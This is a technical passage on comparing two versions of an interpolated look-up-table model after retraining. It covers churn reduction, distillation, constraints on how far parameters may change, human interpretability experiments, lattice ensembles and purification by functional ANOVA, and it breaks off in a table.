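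In the simplest case, a share s of the examples lies exactly on one vertex and no penalty applies. The vertex's parameter can then move by √(ε/s) before the mean squared error rises by ε. Suppose the error is 0.1 and we accept an increase of 1%, or 0.001. If the vertex has 10% of the data, its parameter can move by 0.1. If it has 0.012%, the share in the sparse medical bin described earlier, its parameter can move by 2.9, far more than the full range of a score between 0 and 1.

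The same researchers tried to map the set by refitting models to bootstrap samples, but the refitted models were often too similar to cover it properly. So a difference can exceed the retraining noise even though the new data do not require it. Their method can also find the good model closest to one a user asks for, and this search took about two milliseconds in two examples. If the user asked for the old parameters, the method would find the smallest change that reaches the chosen accuracy on the new data.

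### Keeping parameters close to their old values

Gupta and colleagues suggest another way to limit change, although they did not test it. Training can require every parameter to stay within a fixed margin m of the old one:

|θ_new,v − θ_old,v| ≤ m at every vertex v

If each parameter must stay within m of its old value and the structure is the same, the maximum-change bound guarantees that no output moves by more than m. The constraint excludes no table that meets this guarantee, because each parameter is itself an output. With m = 0.05 and a decision threshold of 0.5, only inputs with old scores between 0.45 and 0.55 can change class. The constraints are linear, so the fitting problem stays convex.

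However, the margin limits real changes as well as noise. If the new data support a rise of 0.2 at one corner, a margin of 0.05 spreads it over at least four retrainings. If a parameter ends up exactly at its limit, the margin may be holding back a real change. Small changes can also add up. Ten retrainings with this margin could move an output by 0.5 unless they all use the same reference table.

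A softer option is to penalise squared distance from the old parameters. This is the global bias that Garcia and Gupta used in lattice regression, with the old table as the bias function. For a vertex with n examples exactly on it and an average label ȳ, the result is

θ_new = (n ȳ + k θ_old)/(n + k)

where k is the strength of the penalty, measured in examples. Suppose that k is 10, the old parameter is 0.4 and the new average is 0.8. With five examples the parameter moves to 0.53, and with 500 it moves to 0.79. So the penalty mostly holds back the parameters with little data, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum change. It also settles the case of two identical inputs, because any change in the sum is divided equally between the two off-diagonal corners.

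In a related method that Côté and Côté tested on boosted additive models, training starts from the old model's predictions instead of from scratch. This cut the change in the curves by about half or more in eight of nine combinations of dataset and target, and in most cases the prediction error rose by less than 1%. The method therefore suppressed noise, usually with little loss of accuracy. But the data were split at random and contained no real change, so the tests did not measure how much the method would delay the response to one.

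### Training against churn

Other methods act on predictions instead of parameters. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) define churn as the percentage of examples that two models classify differently. If the old model is 90% accurate and the new one 91%, churn can range from 1% to 19%. At 1%, every changed prediction is an improvement, and labelling ten of them is enough to establish that the new model is better. At 19%, only ten of every 19 changes are improvements, and establishing the same thing takes almost 1,000 labels.

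Their main method changes the training labels, which are −1 or +1. If the old model classifies an example correctly, the new label is a mixture of the true label and the old model's output; otherwise, it is the true label scaled down. For example, with the mixing weight and the scaling factor both at 0.5, a positive example that the old model scored at 0.6 gets the label 0.8, and one that it scored at −0.4 gets 0.5.

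Cormier and colleagues tested this on three public datasets with three types of model. The second version of each model had 25% more training examples than the first and three to seven extra inputs. Relabelling reduced churn in all nine cases, by between 14% and 46%. The new model's accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points in one case and by 0.1 in another, and otherwise stayed the same or rose slightly. With 30% less churn in one case, the probability that labelling 100 changed predictions would confirm the improvement rose from 42% to 87%.

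They also tried preparing the first model for later updates by training 30 versions in sequence on random subsets of the data, pulling each version towards the one before it. This reduced churn slightly more on average.

In *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021), Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues train the new model on a mixture of the true label and the old model's output for every example, including those the old model got wrong. This is a form of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. They prove that it is closely equivalent to minimising error under a limit on churn, if churn is measured as the distance between predicted probabilities. The 2016 method, by contrast, ignores how confident the old model was when it disagreed with a label, so it can draw the new model away from the old one even if the old probabilities were exactly right.

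In their main experiments, they trained a neural network on 1,000 examples, added 1,000 more and trained a new one, and averaged the results over 100 runs. For each method, they reported the lowest churn it achieved while being at least as accurate as a network retrained from scratch:

| Dataset | From scratch | 2016 method | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.3% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| Electricity | 18.2% | 18.2% | 9.0% |
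| Phishing | 4.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 52.0% | 45.8% | 29.1% |

Distillation had the lowest churn on all 24 datasets in the two main comparisons. When the old model was trained on only 100 examples, distillation was best in only about half of the tests on the same kinds of data.

For a table, we can work out exactly what distillation does. With squared error and a share α for the old output, it is equivalent to minimising

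(1 − α) × average (f_new − y)² + α × average (f_new − f_old)²

The second average is the data-weighted measure of change, Δθᵀ E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ] Δθ, computed on the training inputs. If the data determine all the parameters and there are no other penalties or constraints, the solution is a weighted average of the old table and the ordinary retrained one. In that case, distillation shrinks every parameter difference by the same factor, so it doesn't separate real changes from noise. With α = 0.5, the changes of +0.2 and −0.1 in the listing example become +0.1 and −0.05. Distillation also has no direct effect on a vertex without data, whereas a margin or a penalty on the parameters does.

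Averaging several models can also stabilise predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging networks trained on different bootstrap samples cut churn by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. Training two networks together, with a penalty on disagreement between them, cut it by a further 45% (the median) compared with averaging two. The average of tables with the same structure is itself a table, so averaging them adds no computation at prediction time, and the result is monotonic if all the originals are. However, all the bootstrap samples came from the same training set, so these figures may overstate the benefit when the training data are new. For a table fitted by least squares, the average over many bootstrap samples is close to the ordinary fit to the whole training set, which still changes when that set changes.

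The alternative is to retrain only when there is enough reason to. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes retraining when the probability that the world has changed exceeds the loss from unnecessary churn divided by the loss from keeping an outdated model. If the loss from keeping an outdated model is five times as large, the threshold is 20%. The probability should start higher after a known event, such as a product launch or a price change, and lower in quiet periods.

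## How much can be read from a table with many inputs?

The listing example has four parameters, so a reader can see every difference at a glance. Working models are larger, and their differences get harder to read as the number of inputs grows, even if both tables have the same structure and plenty of data. The tables become enormous, each prediction depends on more parameters, and people lose track of the numbers.

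### Growth in the number of parameters

A table with D inputs and at least two grid values per input has at least 2^D parameters, so each new input at least doubles its size. Gupta and colleagues consider a few million parameters workable on a single machine, which limits the method to little more than 20 inputs. With two values per input, a table with 20 inputs has 1,048,576 parameters, and one with 40 inputs would have about 1.1 trillion, or 4.4 terabytes at four bytes each. With three values per input, a table with only 14 inputs has 4.8 million parameters.

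The 2016 case studies stay inside this limit. Apart from the YouTube model, the researchers compared four tables with random forests, a strong standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees:

| Task | Inputs | Table parameters | Training examples | Table accuracy | Random forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching business listings | 9 | 1,728 | 8,000 | 81.9% | 81.2% |
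| Scoring advertisements | 5 | 32 | 235,996 | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| Deciding whether to show a web page element | 16 | 65,536 | 20,000 | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Combining two predictions of a user's category | 12 | 24,576 | 1.6 million | +9.7% | +9.3% |

For the last task, the researchers reported only the gain in accuracy over the weaker of the two prediction systems. The web page task has low scores because almost all its examples were known to be hard to classify. A linear model scored only 54.6% on it.

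The largest of the four tables was significantly more accurate than the random forest, although it had more than three parameters for every training example. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the monotonicity constraints, which covered 15 of its 16 inputs, kept it from fitting noise. These constraints were also the main computational burden, since they amount to 491,520 comparisons between neighbouring parameters. Training took about five hours on a desktop computer.

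But good accuracy doesn't show that the data determined every parameter. The researchers used no smoothness penalty for the web page model. Training starts from a table that represents a simple linear function, and a vertex that no example reaches keeps its starting value unless a monotonicity constraint moves it. If two such models were trained on different data, Δθ could be exactly zero at some vertices because neither training set had examples there.

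The advertisement model is the only one of the four that a person could read in full. Calibrators reduced it from 1,024 parameters to 57 with no loss of accuracy. Of those 57, 32 are in the table and 25 are in the calibrators, five for each input. But calibrators can only reduce the number of grid values per input, so they can't bring a table with D inputs below 2^D parameters.

Extra grid values for missing data have the opposite effect. Three of the nine inputs in the listing model have a third value that represents missing data. Without those values, the table would have 512 parameters instead of 1,728. The other 1,216, or 70% of the total, all describe pairs of listings in which at least one of the three inputs is missing. An unweighted list of parameter differences would therefore mostly describe incomplete listings, even if such listings were rare.

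### How many parameters share one prediction

In a table with many inputs, a point rarely falls close to a vertex, so the model's output there is a weighted average of many parameters. We can measure how many by dividing one by the sum of the squared interpolation weights. If k vertices have equal weights of 1/k, the sum is k × (1/k)² = 1/k, so the result is k. If the weights are unequal, the result is an effective number of vertices.

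For multilinear interpolation on a two-value grid, the sum of squares is a product with one factor per input:

sum over v of φ_v(x)² = product over d of [x_d² + (1 − x_d)²]

If the calibrated inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, x_d² and (1 − x_d)² both average 1/3. Each factor therefore averages 2/3, and the expected sum of squares is (2/3)^D. Its reciprocal, the effective number of vertices, is (3/2)^D, or about 58 for ten inputs and 3,325 for twenty.

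The nearest corner matters less as D grows. Its weight is a product of D factors that average 3/4, so its average weight is (3/4)^D. Inputs close to any corner also become rarer. The chance that one coordinate is within 0.1 of either end is 0.2, so the share of inputs this close in every coordinate is 0.2^D.

| Inputs | Parameters | Effective vertices, multilinear | Effective vertices, simplex | Average weight of nearest corner, multilinear | Inputs within 0.1 of a corner |
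|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 2 | 56% | 1 in 25 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 24% | 1 in 3,125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 58 | 6 | 5.6% | 1 in 9.8 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,325 | 11 | 0.3% | 1 in 95 trillion |

Because of this dilution, the same parameter difference typically changes predictions less as the number of inputs, D, grows. If one parameter rises by 0.2 and nothing else changes, the typical change in a prediction (the square root of the mean squared change) is 0.2/√(3^D). That is 0.067 for two inputs, 0.0008 for ten and 0.000003 for twenty. The output at that parameter's vertex still rises by the full 0.2, but hardly any real input is near it.

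Small differences in the same direction can matter more than large ones that vary at random. Suppose that retraining a table with ten inputs adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each parameter. Most of the noise cancels in the averaging, so predictions typically move by only 0.026. If retraining also raises every parameter by 0.03, every prediction rises by 0.03, which is slightly more than the typical effect of the noise. A reader who scanned the 1,024 differences would see many of 0.2 or more, in both directions, and would probably miss the shift.

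Simplex interpolation reduces the dilution because it uses at most D + 1 vertices, weighted by the gaps between the sorted coordinates. For evenly spread inputs, the expected sum of the squared weights is 2/(D + 2), so the effective number of vertices is (D + 2)/2. With twenty inputs, this is 11, compared with 3,325 for multilinear interpolation.

Under the simplex rule, equal parameter differences at different corners can have very unequal effects on the predictions. Every prediction in a cell can draw on the same two corners, the one where all inputs are low and the one where all are high. With ten evenly spread inputs, each of these two corners has an average weight of 1/11, or 9%, while each of the 252 corners with five high inputs and five low ones has an average weight of only 0.036%.

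Yes/no inputs also help, because they always sit at one end of their scale and so don't spread the weight. Ten of the sixteen inputs in the web page model are yes/no. If the other six were evenly spread, a multilinear prediction would effectively depend on about 11 vertices instead of 657, and a simplex prediction on about 4. Calibrators can have a similar effect. In the listing model, the calibrator for address similarity is roughly S-shaped, so it moves many values towards the ends of the scale. If all ten inputs of a table were at 0.1 or 0.9, the effective number of vertices would be about 7 instead of 58.

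### Corners that describe impossible cases

Some corners of a large table combine input values that never occur together. The model that combines two predictions of a user's category is an extreme case. Each prediction system assigns seven categories probabilities that sum to 1, and the table takes the first six probabilities from each system as its twelve inputs. At a corner, every input is 0 or 1, but at most one of a system's six probabilities can be 1. Each system can therefore produce only seven of the 64 combinations of 0s and 1s: all zeros, or a single 1 in one of six places.

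That leaves 7 × 7 = 49 possible corners out of 4,096. The model has six tables of this size, one for each of six output categories, and in each, 4,047 parameters are outputs for inputs that the two systems can't produce.

These parameters still affect real predictions. Suppose both systems are undecided between the same two categories and give each a probability of 0.5. Four inputs are then 0.5 and the other eight are 0. This model's simplex rule puts half the weight on the corner with all zeros, where both systems are certain of the seventh category, and half on a corner where each system is certain of two categories at once. Neither corner resembles this case, and the prediction depends only on the average of their two parameters. If retraining raised one parameter by 0.3 and lowered the other by 0.3, the prediction would stay the same.

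In most tables the impossible corners are harder to spot, because facts about the world, rather than simple arithmetic, rule them out. A table for pricing apartments might have a corner with the smallest floor area and the largest number of bathrooms. The parameter there is the model's output for such an apartment, but a reader has no experience to compare it with.

### What people can do with a model's numbers

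An expert with a computer can cope with dilution and impossible corners, since the calculations are simple. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on whether people understand a model better when they can see its numbers. It reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had the help of a linear model, and a fifth had no model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, or only its predictions. The researchers chose the models and apartments so that the two-input and eight-input models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments. Everyone could see all eight inputs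 for each apartment.

After practising on ten apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see the two-input model guessed its predictions best. Those who could see the eight-input model did worst, behind even people who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, but the result was the same in another experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

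Seeing the coefficients did not help people catch the model's mistakes. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than those who couldn't. The second experiment gave the same result.

In one of the other two experiments, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the other, with 800 people, it came back except when a message warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the coefficients probably overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice how odd the apartment was.

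The participants were members of the public who worked on a single task with linear models and didn't have to compare two versions of a model. An engineer who knows a table well might do better. But the participants had trouble with just eight coefficients, and the smallest table in the 2016 case studies has 32 parameters. A linear model is also easier to work out by hand than a table, because each coefficient has the same effect whatever the other inputs are.

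The researchers themselves used the readable bathroom coefficient to design the apartments that would fool the model, and they say this would have been more difficult with a black box. They already knew what they were looking for, so readable parameters seem to be more useful to someone with a specific question than to someone who has to take in the whole model while doing something else.

### Experiments with decision tables

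Decision tables are a closer relative of interpolated tables. They list combinations of conditions and the action for each, without interpolation. Programmers have long used them to set out complicated rules, and researchers have compared them with decision trees and with "structured English" (the same rules written as nested if-statements).

The results are mixed. *Structured tools and conditional logic* reports a laboratory study of two parts of a programmer's work. When people identified which conditions led to which actions, they did best with trees, next best with structured English and worst with tables. When they turned the rules into a sequence of program code, they did equally well with trees and structured English, and again did worst with tables.

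People may also like tables more than their performance with them justifies. *No Ifs, Ands, or Buts*, a paper on a tabular way of writing programs, mentions a study in which people preferred decision tables to if-statements but used them less accurately. *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness* compares tables of rules, decision trees, three-dimensional graphs and criteria weights as displays in DEX, software for building decision-support systems. Participants' ratings of clarity and difficulty clearly favoured trees over the other ways of showing the rules.

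However, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule...*, found that people answered questions about a model more accurately, faster and more confidently with decision tables than with trees or rules. Answering such questions is closer to reading an interpolated table than writing program code is. In a decision table, a person who knows the conditions can go straight to the entry that gives the output, and the same is true at the vertices of an interpolated table.

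Decision tables have the same problem with size. *No Ifs, Ands, or Buts* points out that combining several tables causes a combinatorial explosion, and that splitting them up to avoid this brings back the nested structure they were meant to replace.

### Meaningful parts in a model too large to follow

People often use "interpretability" for two different properties. One is that each part of a model has a meaning. The other, which researchers call simulatability, is that a person can work through the model and say what it will do. A telephone directory has the first property, since every entry is clear, but nobody could compare two editions by reading them through.

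An interpolated table keeps the first property at any size but quickly loses the second as it grows. At two seconds per number, someone could read the differences between two versions of the 32-parameter advertisement table in about a minute. The web page table would take 36 hours, and a table with 20 inputs would take 583 hours, or about 73 working days. The reader would still have to combine the numbers, because interactions and consistent shifts don't appear in any single difference.

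A single prediction is much easier to follow than the whole table. With simplex interpolation and twenty inputs, a patient person could sort the inputs, look up 21 of the million parameters and calculate their weighted average. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* gives some reason to think this matters. In that study, 69 people answered 98 questions about trees, and the results supported measures of comprehensibility based on leaf depth and branching. Depth determines how many steps a reader takes to reach one answer, however large the rest of the tree is. But retraining can change every prediction, so following them one at a time is not a practical way to find out what changed.

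The experience of Google's users fits this argument. Gupta and colleagues had expected both the calibrators and the table's parameters to be interpretable, which they call "half-right". Users often checked the calibrators, which helped them find problems with particular inputs. They seldom examined the table's parameters directly, and these became less useful to read as the number of inputs grew. This evidence is the researchers' impressions, not a controlled test, but it is the only direct evidence here about people who worked with such tables.

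### Looking at slices

One way to make a large comparison manageable is to vary one or two inputs at a time and hold the others fixed. If two inputs of a multilinear table have two grid values each, a slice through them is itself a table with four values. Subtracting the old model's slice from the new model's gives four differences, which are easy to read.

Gupta and colleagues drew a slice like this to compare the advertisement table with a sum of hundreds of decision trees with only one split each. They plotted two of the five inputs and set the other three to their median values. The tree model's slice consisted of flat steps, so the model would often give many advertisements exactly the same score. In live tests, its scores also jumped when inputs near the edge of a step varied slightly. A slice worked well here because the steps ran through the entire model.

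A slice can miss a change completely if the direction of the change depends on an input that the slice holds fixed. Suppose retraining lowers every parameter by 0.2 where a third input is low and raises every parameter by 0.2 where it is high. A slice with the third input at 0.5 shows no change anywhere, although many predictions have moved by nearly 0.2. If the third input is the answer to a yes/no question, its median is one of the two answers, so the slice shows the change for one group and leaves out the opposite change for the other.

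Looking at more slices solves this only for small tables. The advertisement model has ten pairs of inputs, and for each pair the other three inputs have eight combinations of low and high values, so 80 slices show every corner. A model with twenty inputs would need about 50 million slices.

Another option is to plot how the output for one real example changes as a single input varies, which Google's users found helpful. In an illustration by Gupta and colleagues, the plot shows that one input would have to rise from 0.67 to 0.84 to change the model's decision. Drawing the old and new models on the same plot would show whether retraining had moved that threshold. Such a plot is concrete and easy to check, but it describes only one example.

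### Averaging over the other inputs

We can average the change over the other inputs instead of fixing them. This uses the whole table and gives one curve per input. It is also the best way to find a small, consistent shift, because noise at individual vertices cancels out.

Averaging over an input also cancels opposite changes. With independent inputs and multilinear interpolation on a two-value grid, the output is linear in each calibrated input, so averaging over one gives exactly the same result as fixing it at its mean. In the example with the third input, if that input is evenly spread, the average over it is therefore zero everywhere, like the slice through the middle.

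If the inputs are correlated, an average can even have the wrong sign for the cases that matter. In the earlier listing example, the change in score is x(0.2 − 0.3y), where x is the similarity of the titles and y that of the street names. We assumed that 95% of pairs are different businesses on the same street, at (0.1, 0.9), and 5% are branches of a chain, at (0.9, 0.2). To find the effect at a title similarity of 0.9, the usual method sets x to 0.9 for every pair and averages the results:

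0.95 × (−0.063) + 0.05 × 0.126 = −0.054

Retraining raised the scores of the branches, the only pairs in the data with similar titles, by 0.126. The average is nevertheless negative because it consists mostly of pairs with similar titles on the same street, which don't exist in this example. Averaging only over the pairs in the data with similar titles gives the correct 0.126, but then we can't tell how much of the change depends on the titles and how much on the streets.

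Google's users relied on a simpler summary, the correlation between the model's output and each calibrated input. Gupta and colleagues note that an input can be highly correlated with the output only because it resembles another input that strongly affects the output. They also note that a low correlation can mean either that the input is unimportant or that it matters mainly through interactions. Two versions of a model could therefore have the same correlations and treat individual cases quite differently.

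### Ranking the largest changes

A ranked list shows which vertices changed most. Ranking by Δθ alone would favour vertices that no inputs come near, so the ranking should use each difference multiplied by the vertex's average interpolation weight.

Such a list shows large local changes well but can hide broad ones. Suppose a table has ten evenly spread inputs, and retraining adds 0.02 to all 512 parameters where the first input is high and 0.3 to ten of the others. The ten large differences come first on the list, but they raise the average prediction by only 0.003, while the 512 small ones raise it by 0.010. A reader who stopped after ten entries would miss more than three quarters of the average change. Averaging the differences over the other nine inputs would reveal the broad change.

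The list can also include changes that have no effect on real predictions. As shown earlier, equal and opposite changes at the two off-diagonal corners cancel out if two inputs always agree. Both corners can still have substantial average weights, so both would appear near the top of the list. The analyst therefore has to check the listed vertices together on a sample of inputs.

### Checking directions

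Monotonicity is the summary that works best for large tables. Checking it in a table with 20 inputs takes about 10.5 million comparisons, but the result is a short list of whether the output rises or falls with each input. Unlike a slice or an average, this result holds for every combination of input values. Gupta and colleagues found that such a list helped users feel they understood a model and could predict what it would do. Users also worried less about strange behaviour on unfamiliar cases, which test-set accuracy can't rule out.

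The check is very coarse for comparing two versions, though. In the worked listing example, both the old and the new table increase in both inputs, so the list of directions is the same before and after retraining. It doesn't show that the interaction has disappeared or that about 11% of decisions have flipped. Applying the same check to Δθ shows whether the change in score rises or falls steadily with an input. In this example, the change falls as the street names become more similar, wherever the titles have anything in common. But in a large table with some noise in every parameter, the change will almost never rise or fall consistently across the whole table, and a single exception among millions is enough to fail the test.

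### Why raw images and text are out of reach

All of this assumes that the inputs mean something to the reader. Raw images and text fail this condition as well as the limit on size. A small black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a table with two values for each would need about 10^236 parameters. Even if a computer could store them, each vertex would be one particular pattern of black and white pixels. Knowing the output for that pattern tells a reader almost nothing about a similar picture shifted one pixel to the left. (The colour tables described earlier avoid the problem because they process one pixel at a time and have only three or four inputs.)

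A look-up table for text is no easier to read. If each input recorded whether a document contains a certain word, a table for a 10,000-word vocabulary would need 2^10,000 parameters and would still ignore word order.

To use a table on such data, engineers first have to reduce it to a few meaningful scores. In the listing model, other software has already turned each pair of titles into a similarity score. In the model for user categories, two systems each reduce a large set of inputs to a handful of probabilities, and the table only learns how much weight to give each system in different situations.

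Comparing two such tables covers only this last step. If engineers retrain one of the systems that produce the scores and leave the table unchanged, Δθ is zero at every vertex, but the final predictions can still change because the same user may now have different scores. To explain that change, engineers would have to compare the two versions of the retrained system, whose parameters may not be interpretable.

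## Can models built from many small tables be compared?

A single table can take little more than 20 inputs, and long before that it becomes hard to read. Engineers therefore combine many small tables into models that can handle dozens of inputs. The parameters of these combined models are no longer outputs of the whole model, and two models with identical predictions can have quite different parameters. For some designs, a short calculation makes the parameters comparable again.

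### Adding up small tables

In *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices*, Canini, Cotter and colleagues (2016) add up the outputs of many tables that each use only a few inputs:

F(x) = α_0 + α_1 f_1(x) + α_2 f_2(x) + … + α_L f_L(x)

Each f is a table over its own subset of the inputs, and each α is a weight, which joint training can absorb into the table's parameters. A table with six inputs and two grid values per input has 64 parameters, so 350 such tables have 22,400. The researchers used a model of this size for a task with 54 inputs, for which a single table would need 18 quadrillion parameters.

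The subsets of inputs are chosen at random or with an algorithm called Crystals. Crystals trains a small table on every pair of inputs, measures how much the slopes on opposite sides of the table differ, and puts strongly interacting inputs in the same subset.

On the 54-input task of judging whether a result suited a user, the ensemble was 0.25 to 0.3 percentage points more accurate than a random forest and needed about a tenth of the memory and evaluation time. On Adult, a public dataset for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, an ensemble of 50 tables had a test accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 85.4% for a single monotonic table and 85.2% for a random forest.

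A small example from the same paper has four inputs and three tables:

| Table | Both inputs low | Only the lower-numbered input high | Only the higher-numbered input high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Inputs 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Inputs 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When all four inputs are high, the model outputs 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4, a value that appears in none of the tables. Each parameter is the output of its own table but only one part of the model's output.

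### The same predictions from different parameters

The top two tables share input 2. Suppose we lower the 0.9 and the 1 in the top table by 0.2, and raise the two values in the middle table where input 2 is high from 0 and 1 to 0.2 and 1.2. The top table's output falls by 0.2 times input 2 and the middle table's rises by the same amount, so no prediction changes. But subtracting the old parameters from the new ones would show four changes of 0.2.

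This can happen in any model of the form g(x, y) + h(y, z), because any function of y that fits on the grid can move from one table to the other. The effect is similar to the trade-off between a calibrator and a table, but freezing the calibrators doesn't prevent it.

Monotonicity constraints rule out some splits but still allow more than one. If each table in the example must be monotonic in input 2, at most 0.2 can move from the top table to the middle one. Moving more would make the top table decrease in input 2 when input 1 is high. Nothing can move the other way, because the middle table is already flat in input 2 when input 3 is low.

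Adding up the largest difference from each table still gives a bound on how far predictions can move. Here the bound is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, although the predictions don't change.

Canini and colleagues prove that if the small tables share one calibrator per input, their sum equals a single table over all the inputs, under either interpolation rule. Each vertex value in the merged table is the sum of the corresponding values from the small tables, as in the calculation that gave 2.4. The merged parameters are again outputs of the whole model, so we can compare two versions exactly by subtracting their merged parameters one by one, even if the versions group their inputs differently.

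The researchers merged tables mainly for speed. In one model with 14 inputs, replacing 300 nine-input tables with one large table reduced the parameters from 153,600 to 16,384 and cut memory and evaluation time by a factor of ten. With 54 inputs, the merged table would be too large to store, but adding up 350 numbers still gives the value at any particular vertex.

Merging fails if each small table has its own calibrators. Separate calibrators can improve accuracy, which was 74.8% with them and 74.5% with shared ones in a test with 29 inputs and 500 tables. With separate calibrators and two vertices per input, only a constant can move between tables without changing the predictions, unless the two calibrators for the shared input have the same shape. If their shapes are nearly the same, very different parameters can still give nearly the same predictions.

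### Purification, step by step

A merged table is as hard to read as any other large table. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) keeps the small tables and uses a rule to determine how the model is split among them. An interaction table may contain only what functions of fewer inputs cannot express. For a two-input table, this means every row and column must average zero, weighted by how often each combination of inputs occurs. This split, called the functional ANOVA, is unique unless the inputs are completely redundant.

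Their algorithm, purification, works as follows for a two-input table:

1. Subtract each row's weighted average from the row, and add it to the one-input table for the input that labels the rows.
2. Do the same with the columns.
3. Repeat both steps until all the averages are zero, because correcting the columns can disturb the rows.
4. Move the average of each one-input table into a constant, the intercept.

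If a model has tables with more inputs, the algorithm starts with the largest and works down. Each time it subtracts an amount, it adds the same amount elsewhere, so the predictions stay the same.

One example is the logical function AND, which is 1 if x and y are both 1 and 0 otherwise, with equal weight on all four combinations. The row for y = 0 contains 0 and 0, so nothing moves. The row for y = 1 contains 0 and 1, so its average of 0.5 moves to the effect of y, leaving −0.5 and 0.5. The column for x = 0 now contains 0 and −0.5, which average −0.25, and the column for x = 1 contains 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. Moving these averages to the effect of x leaves 0.25 where the inputs agree and −0.25 where they differ. Finally, the effect of y is 0 or 0.5, so its average of 0.25 moves to the intercept.

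We can do the same for OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR, which is 1 if exactly one is:

| Function | Intercept | Effect of each input (at 0, at 1) | Interaction if inputs agree | Interaction if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| OR | 0.75 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| XOR | 0.50 | 0, 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

AND and OR have interactions of the same size and opposite sign, and both have the pattern of XOR. This is easy to miss before purification. Because x AND y equals x + y − (x OR y), one model could store AND in its interaction table with no separate effects, while another could store x and y as separate effects and a negative OR in its interaction table. These tables would differ by 1 or 2 at three of the four corners, even though the models compute the same function.

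Purification also resolves the four-input example. With equal weights, the total effect of raising input 2 is 0.8 both before the shift between tables (0.55 + 0.25) and after it (0.35 + 0.45). The shift doesn't change the purified interaction tables either.

### How quickly it converges

Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass over both the rows and the columns is enough if the weights are equal along either. For other weights, they show that at most log2(M/ε) passes are needed to reduce the unpurified amount from M to ε. This means the amount at least halves with each pass, so ten passes would remove at least 99.9% of it.

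The bound is too optimistic for strongly correlated inputs. Suppose that two yes/no inputs are each "yes" half the time and agree in 95% of cases, and that the interaction table contains only an effect of x. Averaging over x first removes nine tenths of the unpurified amount, but each later pass removes only a tenth of what is left. Removing 99.9% of the original amount takes about 45 passes. This is still trivial for a computer, but the program should check the averages instead of stopping after a fixed number of passes. In the researchers' simulations with random tables, the first pass moved almost everything.

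### What purification changed on real data

Lengerich and colleagues applied the method to boosted trees with at most two levels of splits and to additive models that learn single-input effects before interactions. The boosted trees changed more because their training doesn't favour single-input effects over interactions.

In a model of California house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco caused this, and purification removed it. On the COMPAS data, the purified effects of boosted trees with interactions agreed with those of other models much better than did the effects learned by boosted trees without interactions.

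In an additive model of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the curve for age. It changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, a lot because that input was in many interactions. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Since purification doesn't change the model's predictions, the noise must already have been in the interaction tables. Purified curves may therefore vary more between retrainings than raw ones, so a person comparing two retrained models should estimate the retraining noise after purification.

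The researchers also re-examined an earlier study that questioned whether random forests could learn interactions between genetic variants. That study generated several kinds of data, including one meant to contain only an interaction and another that added separate effects. After purification, the interaction was equally strong in both, but the separate effects were three times as strong in the second. The forests had mainly found interactions between inputs with strong separate effects, a more favourable result than the original study suggested.

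### Adapting the method to interpolation

Lengerich and colleagues designed purification for step functions, in which each stored value applies to a whole bin and is weighted by the share of data in that bin. In an interpolated table, a stored value applies fully only at its vertex. If the inputs are independent, the algorithm is still exact when each vertex's average interpolation weight replaces the bin's share.

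If the inputs are correlated, the grid may not be able to represent the average of a slice exactly. For example, suppose a table's output is x, and the average of x for a given y is y². The algorithm would have to move y² into the one-input table for y, but a table with two vertices can represent only a straight line.

A least-squares fit avoids this problem. We fit a sum of one-input tables to the interaction table's outputs over a sample of inputs, move the fitted part into the one-input tables, and keep the remainder as the interaction. Both parts stay on the grid, so the predictions don't change. The split is unique as long as the sample determines the one-input effects.

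Interpolation also changes how much a purified parameter contributes to the output. Interpolating the AND table gives the output xy. If x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, purification gives the same corner values as before, including an interaction of ±0.25. But most inputs now fall between the corners, where the interaction is weaker, so its typical size (root mean square) is 0.083 instead of 0.25.

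### Using one input distribution for both versions

The weights in purification come from the inputs, so a change in the inputs can look like a change in the model. Suppose the model is AND before and after retraining, with independent inputs, and x is 1 half the time. In the old data, y is also 1 half the time, but in the new data it is 1 in 80% of cases. If we purify each version with its own data, we get:

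| Quantity | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.25 | 0.40 |
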